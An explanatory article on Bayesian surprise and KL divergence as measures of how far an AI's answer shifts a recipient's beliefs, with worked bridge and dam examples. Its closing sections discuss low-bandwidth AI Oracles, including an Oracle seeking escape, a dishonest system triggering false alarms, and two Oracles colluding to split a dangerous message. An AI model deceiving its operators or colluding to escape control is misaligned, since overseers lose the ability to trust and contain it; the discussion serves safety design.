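# Bayesian surprise and changes in belief as a measure of an answer's impact

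## What does it mean to measure an answer by the beliefs it changes?

Bayesian surprise measures how much a piece of information changes its recipient's beliefs. It compares the probabilities that a person or system assigned to the possible facts before the information arrived with the probabilities afterwards, and expresses the difference as a single number, in bits. Its formula, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, comes from statistics and information theory. Itti and Baldi proposed it as a general definition of surprise in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, and Baldi and Itti (2010) wrote in *Of bits and wows* that one can measure the information in data by "the effect this data has on its observer".

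For answers from AI systems, the practical question is how much influence they have. AI safety researchers use the term Oracle for a proposed system that can only answer questions and cannot spend money, run programs or operate machines. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the observation that even a perfectly contained Oracle affects the world through what it tells people. One of the paper's two designs restricts the Oracle to a limited list of approved answers.

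### Three places to measure

One could look for an answer's influence in the message itself, in the beliefs of the person or system that receives it, or in what that recipient then does. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which explained Claude Shannon's new theory to a wider audience, Weaver (1949) distinguished three similar problems: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning affects conduct.

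In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured a message by counting the possible messages it was selected from, and set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver gives the example of a sender who can choose between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single on-or-off signal can identify either one, so the choice involves one bit. This count doesn't depend on what the reader already believes, so "unsafe" counts the same whether it astonishes an engineer or repeats what the engineer already knew.

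Measuring an answer by what people do misses any change in belief that doesn't change their plans. An engineer who would inspect a bridge at any risk above 5% will inspect it whether she puts the risk at 10% or 50%. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures such changes directly. In its experiment, 304 people marked on a slider, from 0% to 100%, how probable a factual claim was or how far they agreed with an opinion. They then read an AI-generated response and marked the slider again. The slider had no 50% position, so everyone had to take a side. This let the researchers separate a "belief switch", where someone crosses to the other side, from a "belief shift", where the strength of the belief moves towards or away from the AI's position. Highly confident responses tended to shift beliefs but reversed fewer stances. Counting only reversals would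 therefore understate the effect of those responses, because it would include a move from 49% to 51% but leave out one from 51% to 95%.

The recipient's beliefs lie between the message and the conduct, but they don't exactly match Weaver's middle level, which is about understanding, because a recipient can understand an answer perfectly without believing it. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (beim Graben, 2025) uses the KL divergence to measure a message's impact on someone's beliefs and connects it with Weaver's third level rather than the second. Weaver might have agreed, since he argued that a message that doesn't affect conduct has no detectable effect. But he also wanted a broad definition of conduct, and a broad enough definition would include moving a slider to report a belief.

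### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Measuring a change in belief requires beliefs that come in degrees. In the Bayesian approach, a probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the probabilities of all the possibilities under consideration add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* relates these numbers to betting. Someone who believes to degree 0.1 that a bridge is unsafe should be willing to pay up to 10 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the bridge is unsafe. According to the entry, the link is loose, because a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price.

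Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge is unsafe and a 90% chance that it is safe. These two possibilities make up the hypothesis space, the list of possibilities over which we measure the engineer's beliefs, and the two percentages are the prior. The engineer asks an AI system, which replies either "unsafe" or "safe". It replies "unsafe" to 90% of questions about unsafe bridges and "safe" to 90% of questions about safe ones. These figures are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of a given answer if a given possibility is true, which is different from the probability that the possibility is true given the answer.

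Multiplying each prior probability by each likelihood gives the probability of every combination of bridge and reply.

| | Reply "unsafe" | Reply "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is unsafe | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Bridge is safe | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

When the reply arrives, the engineer crosses out the column for the reply that did not happen. The remaining column adds up to less than 100%, so the engineer scales it up to 100%, keeping the ratio between its entries. The ratio stays the same because both entries are for combinations that include the reply received, so the reply gives no reason to change their relative probability. The scaled entries are the posterior probabilities. After "unsafe", 9% and 9% become 50% and 50%. After "safe", 1% and 81% become about 1.2% and 98.8%.

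Bayes' rule is the same procedure in one line. Write $h$ for a possibility and $a$ for the answer:

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(a)}$$

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior, and the denominator is the total probability of the answer, which is the column total in the table. For the answer "unsafe" the rule gives $0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5$, and for "safe" it gives $0.1 \times 0.1 / 0.82 \approx 0.012$.

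The first figure is lower than the 90% many people expect because, by the engineer's own prior, safe bridges are nine times as common as unsafe ones. Of 1,000 such bridges, the AI would raise correct alarms about 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and false alarms about 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of its alarms would be false.

The arithmetic is shorter in odds. The engineer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the bridge is unsafe. An "unsafe" reply is nine times as probable if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. A "safe" reply divides them by nine, to 1 to 81. In this sense the two replies are equally strong evidence, but they change the engineer's belief by very different amounts.

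Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that this prior and these likelihoods call for (the warranted change), but an actual engineer might overreact to the answer or dismiss it.

### From probabilities to bits

In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville build up the formula from Paul Revere's lanterns, a signal in the American Revolution. One lantern in the church steeple meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. If the probability of a land approach was 0.5 before the signal, one lantern raises it to 1. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the lantern provides 1 bit about the land approach.

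The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must double to reach it. The logarithm of 8 is 3, because 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. A ratio of 1 (no change) has logarithm 0, and a ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so a probability that halves scores −1 bit. Logarithms are useful because they turn multiplication into addition. Shannon gave the example of electrical relays with two positions. Each extra relay doubles the number of states the set can be in, which adds 1 to the logarithm of that number. Likewise, a probability that rises from one eighth to one quarter and then to one half has doubled twice, for 2 bits.

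The lantern leaves only one possibility standing. After the AI's reply the engineer still has two, and one of them has become more probable while the other has become less so. Getting a single number out of this takes an average of the logarithms, with each possibility weighted by its posterior probability. That average is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior}) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid a)}{P(h)}$$

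The sum has one term for each possibility in the hypothesis space, so for the bridge it has two terms per reply. With the posterior first and the prior second, this sum is the Bayesian surprise of the answer.

| Reply | Possibility | Prior | Posterior | Log of ratio | Weighted by posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Bridge is unsafe | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.322 | 1.161 |
| "Unsafe" | Bridge is safe | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.848 | −0.424 |
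| "Safe" | Bridge is unsafe | 0.10 | 0.012 | −3.036 | −0.037 |
| "Safe" | Bridge is safe | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.134 | 0.133 |

The reply "unsafe" therefore has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.74 bits, and the reply "safe" has about 0.10 bits. By this measure, "unsafe" changes the engineer's beliefs nearly eight times as much as "safe", even though the AI is equally reliable whether the bridge is safe or unsafe. The engineer already thought that the bridge was probably safe, so the reply "safe" had only a 10% doubt to reduce.

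*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the KL divergence as an average excess of surprise, and the 0.74 bits in the bridge example fit that description. The surprisal of a discovery is the negative logarithm of the probability someone gave it beforehand, so improbable discoveries score high. Suppose that the AI has replied "unsafe", that the right probability that the bridge is unsafe is now 50%, and that an inspection is about to settle the matter. A colleague who never heard the reply still holds the 10% prior. Their surprisal will be 3.32 bits if the bridge proves unsafe and 0.15 bits if it proves safe, which averages 1.74 bits at even odds. The engineer's surprisal will be exactly 1 bit in either case. The difference of 0.74 bits is the average extra surprisal from facing the inspection with the old beliefs instead of the new ones.

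The AI safety paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses this same formula. It tracks the posterior probability of a hidden yes-or-no hypothesis and, at each step, computes the KL divergence of the new probability from the old one.

### Properties of the KL divergence

**Bayesian surprise is zero only if the answer changes no beliefs.** An AI that was right only half the time would say "unsafe" equally often for both kinds of bridge, so Bayes' rule would leave the engineer at 10%. Beim Graben gives two other cases, a message that the recipient cannot process and a message that only confirms an earlier one. A reply in a language the engineer cannot read therefore scores zero, as does a second copy of a reply the engineer has already taken in.

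**The score is never negative.** Single terms can be negative, as the table shows, but their total cannot, because no one can predict better on average than by using the probabilities that actually govern the outcome. A reply can therefore score by making someone less certain. The "unsafe" reply takes the engineer from fairly sure to completely undecided, and it scores 0.74 bits. The score also doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. Half of the "unsafe" replies in this example are false alarms, and they change the engineer's beliefs exactly as much as the correct ones.

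**Swapping the two distributions gives a different number.** With the prior first and its probabilities as weights, "unsafe" scores 0.53 bits and "safe" 0.18, so "unsafe" scores about three times as much as "safe" instead of nearly eight times. Putting the posterior first also keeps the score finite when an answer settles a question. If the AI is never wrong, "unsafe" takes the engineer from 10% to 100%, and the Bayesian surprise is the base-2 logarithm of 10, about 3.32 bits. The swapped version would be infinite because it would divide the prior's 90% for "safe" by a posterior of zero.

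**Bayesian surprise is infinite if the posterior allows what the prior ruled out.** If the engineer had given the bridge a 0% chance of being unsafe and then moved to 5%, the ratio would have a zero denominator. A recipient who follows Bayes' rule never makes that move, since zero times any likelihood is still zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even very surprising evidence cannot raise a degree of belief that starts at zero. But people don't always follow the rule, and on a slider like the one Wu and colleagues used, where 0% meant "certainly false", anyone who moved up from 0% would score an infinite surprise. The sensible reading is that the person was never quite certain.

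The KL divergence also fails to behave like a distance when beliefs change in steps. Suppose a second AI, just as reliable as the first and with independent errors, also replies "unsafe". The engineer's belief that the answer is "unsafe" goes from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. The first step scores 0.74 bits and the second 0.53, for a total of 1.27 bits. If both replies had arrived together, the single change from 10% to 90% would have scored 2.54 bits, exactly twice as much. Adding up the surprise of each answer therefore does not give the surprise of the conversation as a whole, and anyone who reports a total has to state whether it is the sum of the steps or the score for the overall change.

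### Whose probabilities, and what moved them

The formula that measures changes in beliefs about bridges can also measure changes in what the recipient is likely to do, if we have probabilities for the recipient's actions. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities, both of the state of the world that the sender observed and of the act that the receiver will perform. If Revere was equally likely to announce a land or a sea approach, and one lantern makes it certain that he will announce land, the lantern provides 1 bit about his action as well as 1 bit about how the British are coming.

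Calcott and colleagues object that a signal can carry this sort of information without having any influence. In their simplest case, a sender puts identical signals on two channels, only one of which reaches the receiver. Anyone who watched the unconnected channel could predict the receiver's action perfectly, so by Skyrms's measure it carries the full 1 bit about that action, even though cutting it would not affect what the receiver does. Skyrms's measure captures what an observer could learn from a signal, which is useful to know (a predator could exploit it), but finding the signal's effect requires tracing what causes what.

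The same objection applies to answers. If the AI's reply also goes into a log file that the engineer never opens, the file contains as much information about the bridge as the reply did, but it has influenced nobody. For Bayesian surprise to measure an answer's influence, the prior and posterior must belong to someone who received the answer, and the answer must have caused the change between them. Ratings taken just before and just after a response, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, come fairly close to meeting these conditions, though some people would probably change their rating a little just from thinking about the claim again.

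## How does belief change differ from a count of bits?

In ordinary text storage, the six letters of "unsafe" take up 48 bits. If the AI in the bridge example can reply only "unsafe" or "safe", one bit is enough to transmit its choice. The engineer gave "unsafe" a probability of 18%, so that reply has a surprisal of 2.47 bits, and it changes the engineer's beliefs about the bridge by 0.74 bits. These four figures measure different things. The length of a message limits how far it can change beliefs on average, but doesn't limit how far one particular answer can change them.

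### From experiments to surprise

The practice of scoring information by its effect on beliefs began in statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Shannon's theory of communication to scientific experiments. An unknown fact about the world, such as the strength of a new kind of steel, takes the place of the sender's message, and the result of the experiment takes the place of the received signal. The scientist starts with a prior over the fact's possible values. Lindley scored a result by how much it lowered the entropy of the scientist's beliefs, and scored the whole experiment by averaging over its possible results. He wanted to design experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", so his score also suits answers that change someone's mind without changing their plans.

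Statisticians have not settled on one measure of this kind. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, set out minimal requirements and found that every measure meeting them reflects how much the likelihood ratio varies from one result to another. In the bridge example, that ratio is the number by which each reply multiplied the engineer's odds, 9 for "unsafe" and 1/9 for "safe".

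In 2005, Itti and Baldi considered a single observation rather than an experiment. They argued first that surprise requires uncertainty, because nothing could surprise an observer who predicted everything. Second, surprise depends on what the observer expects, so the same data can surprise one person and not another, or surprise the same person only once. They concluded that a definition of surprise must use probabilities and compare a prior with a posterior. They used the KL divergence for this comparison and proposed a unit called the "wow", equal to one bit, for a twofold change in the probability of one hypothesis.

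They called this the only consistent definition of surprise. That seems too strong, since many formulas compare a prior with a posterior and the two premises do not single one out. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, had used the KL divergence with the prior as its first argument. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, analysed 18 definitions from neuroscience and psychology. They illustrated the main division with a person who expects a warm, sunny morning but opens the curtains and finds the street covered in snow. The surprise could lie in the failed prediction or in the person's new distrust of weather forecasts. Following earlier authors, they called the first "puzzlement" and the second "enlightenment". Surprisal measures puzzlement, and Bayesian surprise measures enlightenment.

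### Rare data that change nothing

Baldi's main example is television snow, the flickering dots on an old set with no signal. He called it the most boring of all television programmes, although by Shannon's measure it carries the most information. Suppose the screen has 640 by 480 pixels, and each is black or white with equal probability, independently of the others. Every possible frame then has a surprisal of 307,200 bits, one for each pixel.

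Suppose also that the viewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the television losing its signal. The first frame of snow makes the viewer practically certain that the signal has gone, which is a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits. The second frame has the same surprisal as the first, because its dots are just as hard to predict. But the viewer already knows that the signal has gone, so the Bayesian surprise of the second frame and every later one is practically zero. Itti and Baldi made the same point about a shower of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps triggering simple detectors of colour and movement but soon stops being surprising.

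Bayes' rule uses only the relative likelihoods of the data under the various hypotheses, so data that are equally improbable under all of them do not change any hypothesis's probability. If the AI ended each reply about the bridge with a random 20-digit reference number, the number would add 66 bits of surprisal, and software that looks for unusual messages would flag every reply, but the engineer would learn nothing more about the bridge.

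Conversely, the same number of bits can affect people very differently. Baldi's example is the genome of the AIDS virus, which is about 10,000 letters long and uses an alphabet of four. At 2 bits per letter, it contains about 20,000 bits for any reader, but it means a great deal to a medical researcher and almost nothing to a layman.

The two measures also diverge as an observer learns. Baldi showed that in simple cases the Bayesian surprise of each new observation shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations so far. Someone who flips a coin of unknown bias learns a lot from the first few flips. By the hundredth flip, the average Bayesian surprise has fallen to about 0.007 bits, while the surprisal is still about 1 bit per flip if the coin is fair.

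### Experiments on rarity and updating

Itti and Baldi tested whether people look at what is surprising. Eight observers watched clips from a set of 50, totaling about 25 minutes, that included street scenes, video games and television broadcasts. Four observers saw each clip, and an eye tracker recorded 10,192 rapid eye movements. For each movement, the researchers compared where the gaze landed with random places on the screen, using six computer-generated maps. Each map scored every location for a different property, and one of these properties was Bayesian surprise.

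Observers directed 72% of their gaze movements to locations with above-average surprise. The figure was 84% when all four observers of a clip chose the same target. Surprise also separated gaze targets from random places better than the other maps did, scoring nearly 20% higher than a map of visual outliers and 60% higher than a map of local entropy. Those two maps are the closest to measures of rarity and bit content, so the result suggests that belief change predicts where people look better than either of those does.

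But the "beliefs" in this experiment belonged to a model of early vision, not to the observers. The model consisted of 72 simple detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion, and tracked which descriptions best fitted each small patch of the picture. Itti and Baldi said that it left out the observers' cognitive beliefs. If a caption announced the end of a war, an observer might change dozens of beliefs, while the map would score only some moving letters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the formula measures changes in belief about propositions, the kind of belief that answers mostly affect.

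O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate cortex*, separated how unexpected an event was from how much it changed beliefs by telling people which unexpected events mattered. Seventeen participants looked as quickly as they could at dots that appeared one at a time on a circle. The dots stayed in one part of the circle for 10 to 20 trials, then moved to another part and changed colour. The exceptions were grey dots, a quarter of the total, which could appear anywhere. Participants knew that grey dots did not help predict later ones. A grey dot in an odd place was therefore as unexpected as the first dot of a new colour, but only the new colour gave a reason to expect later dots somewhere else.

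Participants were slower to move their eyes in both cases. After a grey dot, they took an average of 408 milliseconds to reach the next dot, compared with 402 for expected dots generally, so they had apparently not shifted their expectations towards the grey dot. They looked longer at the first dot of a new colour than at grey or expected dots. These results suggest that rarity slows the response and updating prolongs the inspection, though the evidence for the effect of updating is weaker. The reported p-value for the difference in looking time between grey dots and the first dots of a new colour is 0.03. Given the size of the effect, this must come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06.

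Brain scans gave similar evidence. O'Reilly and colleagues used an ideal Bayesian learner to calculate the surprisal and the KL divergence on every trial. Activity in part of the parietal cortex followed the surprisal, while activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, followed the KL divergence. In their review *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* (2016), Kolling, Behrens and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, took this as evidence that the region's activity reflects updating and not just the difficulty of responding. Other experiments make the location less certain. According to *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, the same region reflected updating in two studies but surprise in another.

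A task in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* is closer to the case of answers, because the participants reported a belief. On each trial they saw a shape and heard a tone, each of which could point to winning or losing money. Only the shapes or only the tones were predictive at a time, with 90% reliability, and the participants marked on a bar which they thought were predictive. Suppose someone is 90% sure it is the shapes, the shape points to a win and the tone to a loss, and the person loses. The numbers are the same as for the bridge. The loss had a probability of 18%, so its surprisal is 2.47 bits. It raises the probability that the tones are predictive from 10% to 50%, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits.

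Now suppose the shape and the tone both point to a win and the person loses anyway. This loss had a probability of only 10%, so its surprisal is higher, at 3.32 bits. But the loss was equally improbable whether the shapes or the tones were predictive, so the person has no reason to move the mark on the bar, and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

Studies in this literature use the word "surprise" for different quantities. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* follows Itti and Baldi in calling the KL divergence "Bayesian surprise", but notes that other researchers call it "model updating" and keep "surprise" for surprisal. Anyone comparing studies has to check which formula each one uses.

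### The average over all possible answers

For single messages, surprisal and Bayesian surprise can be hundreds of thousands of bits apart. Their averages are more closely related. To find the average Bayesian surprise of a reply that has not yet arrived, multiply the Bayesian surprise of each possible answer by the probability of that answer, and add up the results:

$$\sum_a P(a) \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid a)}{P(h)} \;=\; \sum_{a,h} P(a,h)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,h)}{P(a)\,P(h)}$$

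The right-hand side follows because $P(a)\,P(h \mid a)$ is $P(a,h)$, the probability that possibility $h$ is true and the answer is $a$. The right-hand side is the definition of mutual information in Shannon's theory. Mutual information measures how much the answer and the truth depend on each other, and it is zero if they are independent.

For the bridge, the average is 0.18 × 0.74 + 0.82 × 0.10, or about 0.21 bits. The identity holds only when the posterior comes first in the KL divergence. Baldi's 2002 version puts the prior first, so its average is a different quantity.

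The formula for mutual information treats answers and possibilities alike, so one can also read it the other way round, as the amount that knowing the truth would reduce uncertainty about the answer:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{truth})$$

Here $H(\text{answer})$ is the entropy of the reply before it arrives, and $H(\text{answer} \mid \text{truth})$ is the average entropy that would remain for someone who already knew the state of the bridge. The engineer's uncertainty about the reply is 0.68 bits. Someone who knew that the bridge was unsafe still couldn't be sure what the AI would say, because it makes mistakes 10% of the time. Their uncertainty would be 0.47 bits. The difference is again 0.21 bits, so less than a third of the engineer's uncertainty about the reply comes from the state of the bridge, and the rest comes from the AI's errors.

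This version leads directly to a limit. The remaining entropy cannot be negative, so the average Bayesian surprise cannot exceed the entropy of the answer. That entropy in turn cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. To see why, take the KL divergence of the answers' actual probabilities from a distribution that gives each answer the probability $1/N$. It works out as $\log_2 N - H(\text{answer})$, and a KL divergence is never negative. A channel of $n$ bits can transmit $2^n$ different answers, and the base-2 logarithm of $2^n$ is $n$. **A channel of *n* bits therefore cannot change a Bayesian recipient's beliefs by more than *n* bits on average.**

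The proof holds for any hypothesis space, including one that covers the engineer's beliefs about the bridge, the AI's reliability and everything else together. This makes a bit limit attractive for safety, because one can count the possible answers without knowing anything about the reader. But the count must include every signal the reader could notice. If a system can reply "yes" or "no" or leave the answer blank, there are three possible answers, and the limit is 1.58 bits.

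The average change in belief also cannot exceed the entropy of the recipient's prior, by the same argument with the roles exchanged. For the bridge, that entropy is 0.47 bits. An AI that was never wrong would reach this limit with a one-word answer. A thousand-page report could not, on average, change the engineer's beliefs about the bridge's safety by more than that, though it might change their beliefs on many other subjects.

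### What a single answer can do

A single answer has its own limit, which also follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing both sides of the rule by the prior gives

$$\frac{P(h \mid a)}{P(h)} = \frac{P(a \mid h)}{P(a)} \le \frac{1}{P(a)}$$

because a likelihood is a probability and cannot be greater than 1. No possibility can therefore become more than $1/P(a)$ times as probable as it was. Taking logarithms, every term that goes into the average is at most $-\log_2 P(a)$, the surprisal of the answer, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. **For a recipient who follows Bayes' rule, the Bayesian surprise of an answer is never greater than its surprisal.** People who do not follow the rule can breach this limit, for instance by changing their minds completely after an answer they fully expected.

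Bayesian surprise equals the surprisal of the answer minus the average surprisal it would have for someone who knew the truth, with the possibilities weighted by their posterior probabilities. For "unsafe" this is 2.47 − 1.74, or about 0.74 bits when calculated from the unrounded values. For television snow the two terms are almost identical, since knowing that the signal has gone doesn't help anyone predict the dots. Modirshanechi and colleagues derived a similar relation for the prior-first version and concluded that calculating Bayesian surprise requires the recipient's whole distribution of beliefs, not just the surprisal.

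An answer's Bayesian surprise reaches its upper limit, the surprisal, when the answer was certain to occur under every possibility it does not rule out. Suppose a monitoring system always correctly replies 1 if a dam is about to fail and 0 if it is not, and the operator gives a failure a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the system replies 1, that probability rises to certainty, and the Bayesian surprise and the surprisal both equal the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the system replies 0, the operator's beliefs hardly change, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.0014 bits. The average Bayesian surprise, weighted by the probability of each reply, is about 0.01 bits.

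A reply of one binary digit can change beliefs by 10 bits without breaking the one-bit limit, because that limit applies only to the average over possible replies. The change from a single reply has no maximum. For an event with a prior probability of one in a million, the alarm would change beliefs by about 20 bits.

The effect depends heavily on how reliable the operator thinks the alarm is. Suppose it gives the wrong reply 1% of the time, whether or not the dam is about to fail. Because failures are much rarer than errors, a reply of 1 then raises the probability of a failure from 0.1% to only about 9%, and the Bayesian surprise drops from 10 bits to 0.46. The system still sends one digit, with a surprisal of 6.5 bits.

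### When an answer makes someone less certain

Lindley scored a single result by the drop in entropy, while Itti and Baldi used the KL divergence. Neuroscientists want to know how much one response of a nerve cell reveals about what an animal saw, and *How to measure the information gained from one symbol* (DeWeese and Meister, 1999) compared the two scores in that setting. Both have the same average, the mutual information, but they can give completely different values for a particular message.

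For example, the engineer's beliefs about the bridge have an entropy of 0.47 bits before the reply "unsafe" arrives. The reply moves the engineer to 50%, where the entropy of a yes-or-no question is at its maximum of 1 bit. The entropy has risen by 0.53 bits, so by Lindley's score the reply supplied a negative amount of information, even though the Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits.

| Reply | Probability | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Entropy reduction |
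|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 18% | 2.47 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| "Safe" | 82% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The two scores rank the replies in opposite orders. "Safe" has the larger entropy reduction because it leaves the engineer almost certain. That reduction, 0.37, is more than the reply's surprisal of 0.29, so the surprisal limit does not apply to entropy reduction.

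DeWeese and Meister preferred entropy reduction because it adds up over successive observations. They proved that no other score for single messages does this, and they considered it a serious flaw that the usual score, the KL divergence, does not. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) reports that they also proved the KL divergence is the only one of these scores that is never negative. No single score therefore has both properties. In *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, Bezzi pointed out that any weighted mixture of the two also averages to the mutual information, so there are infinitely many candidates, and recommended choosing according to the question under study.

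Entropy reduction is additive, but it can give a score of zero to a large change in belief. In the bridge example, two independent AIs both reply "unsafe", which raises the engineer's probability that the bridge is unsafe from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. The entropy rises by 0.53 bits and then falls by 0.53 bits, so the steps add up to zero. The score for the whole change is also zero, because a person at 90% is exactly as uncertain as a person at 10%. Entropy reduction therefore can't measure an answer's influence, since it misses the engineer's change from thinking that the bridge is probably safe to thinking that it is probably unsafe.

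Bayesian surprise does register the reversal, but its scores for the two steps do not add up to its score for the overall change. Such mismatches disappear when the scores are averaged. The next table lists all four pairs of replies the engineer could receive from the two AIs.

| Replies | Probability | Sum of the two steps | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe", "unsafe" | 9% | 1.27 | 2.54 |
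| "Unsafe", "safe" | 9% | 1.27 | 0 |
| "Safe", "unsafe" | 9% | 0.28 | 0 |
| "Safe", "safe" | 73% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the AIs disagree, the engineer's belief moves away from 10% and then returns, so the steps add up to more than the overall change, whereas they add up to less when the AIs agree. On average, the sum of the steps equals the overall change, because the information in two replies is the information in the first plus what the second adds for someone who has already heard the first. This is the chain rule for mutual information.

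Entropy reduction is still the right score for how well an answer settles a question. A set of lecture slides, *Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory*, defends using it to score a nerve cell's response because it measures how well an observer of the response knows what the stimulus was. But it can give odd results even for nerve cells. Bezzi considered a cell in a rat's brain that fires only when the rat is in one part of a track. Elsewhere the cell is silent, so its activity is completely predictable. In that one part the firing rate varies, so learning that the rat is there can make an observer less certain of the rate. By entropy reduction, the only location the cell responds to is then the least informative one on the track, whereas by the KL divergence it is the most informative.

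Baldi rejected the difference in entropy because it can be negative. Another drawback is that, for a continuous quantity, it can depend on how the quantity is expressed. For example, an engineer could describe the same beliefs about a square beam in terms of its width or its cross-sectional area. The difference in entropy would generally change with that choice, but the KL divergence would not.

### What a limit on bits secures

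Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle is a safety proposal that relies on a count of bits. They made the worst-case assumptions that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one message would get its keepers to release it. The designers therefore let it choose only from a list of answers they know or strongly suspect to be safe. To allow answers to general questions, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. In the most extreme version, the Oracle answers a single question with "yes" or "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke considered it highly unlikely that either word would set it free.

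An Oracle limited to 5 bits has 32 possible answers, and people can inspect every one before asking the question. Five bits are too few to encode a persuasive argument, a threat or a working computer program. The limit also makes large changes in belief rare, according to the recipient's own probabilities. An answer can produce 15 bits of Bayesian surprise only if the recipient gave it a probability of at most 1 in 32,768. With 32 possible answers, the recipient's probability of receiving any such answer is at most 32 in 32,768, or about 1 in 1,000.

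But the recipient can misjudge how probable each answer is, and an Oracle with aims of its own gives people a reason to doubt their estimates. The limit of *n* bits applies to an average weighted by those estimates, which an Oracle trying to cause alarm would not have to follow. If the operator of the dam believes that the system never makes mistakes, a dishonest system can reply 1 on an ordinary day and change the operator's beliefs by 10 bits, even though the channel's average is supposed to stay below 1 bit. The channel's limit does not prevent this, but some doubt about the system would protect the operator, as in the case of the 1% error rate.

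The limit also does not prevent harm that does not involve an escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke discussed an Oracle that names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Investors who hear the answer may bid up the price and make the answer true. They think the worst questions for this design are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. A recipient who had thought the outcome unlikely but trusted the answer would have a large Bayesian surprise, and their new belief would turn out to be correct because the answer had caused the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it.

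By the chain rule, the limit for a series of answers is the sum of the limits for each answer, so a thousand yes-or-no answers could transmit 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the Oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are dangerous together even though each is harmless alone.

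Using several Oracles does not by itself avoid the problem. In the paper's example, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the escape. The arrangement is safe only if the designers can verify the first half, give that Oracle its reward and shut it down before they ask the second question.

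## Which measure of belief change should be used, and over which beliefs?

When the AI replies "unsafe", the engineer's probability that the bridge is unsafe rises from 10% to 50%. We can report this change as 40 percentage points, a ninefold increase in the odds, or 0.74 bits of Bayesian surprise. These measures can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so choosing one requires a reason. The best available reason comes from economics, but it supports a family of measures, and choosing the KL divergence from that family requires a further assumption.

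### Measures that match the value of news

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, asked which measures of belief change could also be the value of a piece of news to someone making a decision. A decision problem is a list of actions and the payoff of each action under each possibility. News that changes a person's beliefs may lead her to choose a different action. Its value is the expected payoff of the new action minus that of the old one, both calculated from her posterior beliefs because those are the probabilities she now accepts. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if, for some decision problem, it equals this value for every prior and posterior.

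"Quantifying Information and Uncertainty" proves that a measure of belief change is valid exactly when it meets three conditions. It must be zero when beliefs do not change, it must never be negative, and it must be order-invariant, which means that its expected total over two pieces of news does not depend on which arrives first.

Ordinary distances fail the third condition. Suppose the engineer will hear the AI's reply and also see the result of an inspection that settles whether the bridge is safe. The reply won't change her beliefs any further if it comes after the inspection, but both can change them if the reply comes first. The table shows the total change she should expect in each case.

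| Measure | Reply, then inspection | Inspection, then reply |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in probability | 25 points | 18 points |
| Squared change in probability | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

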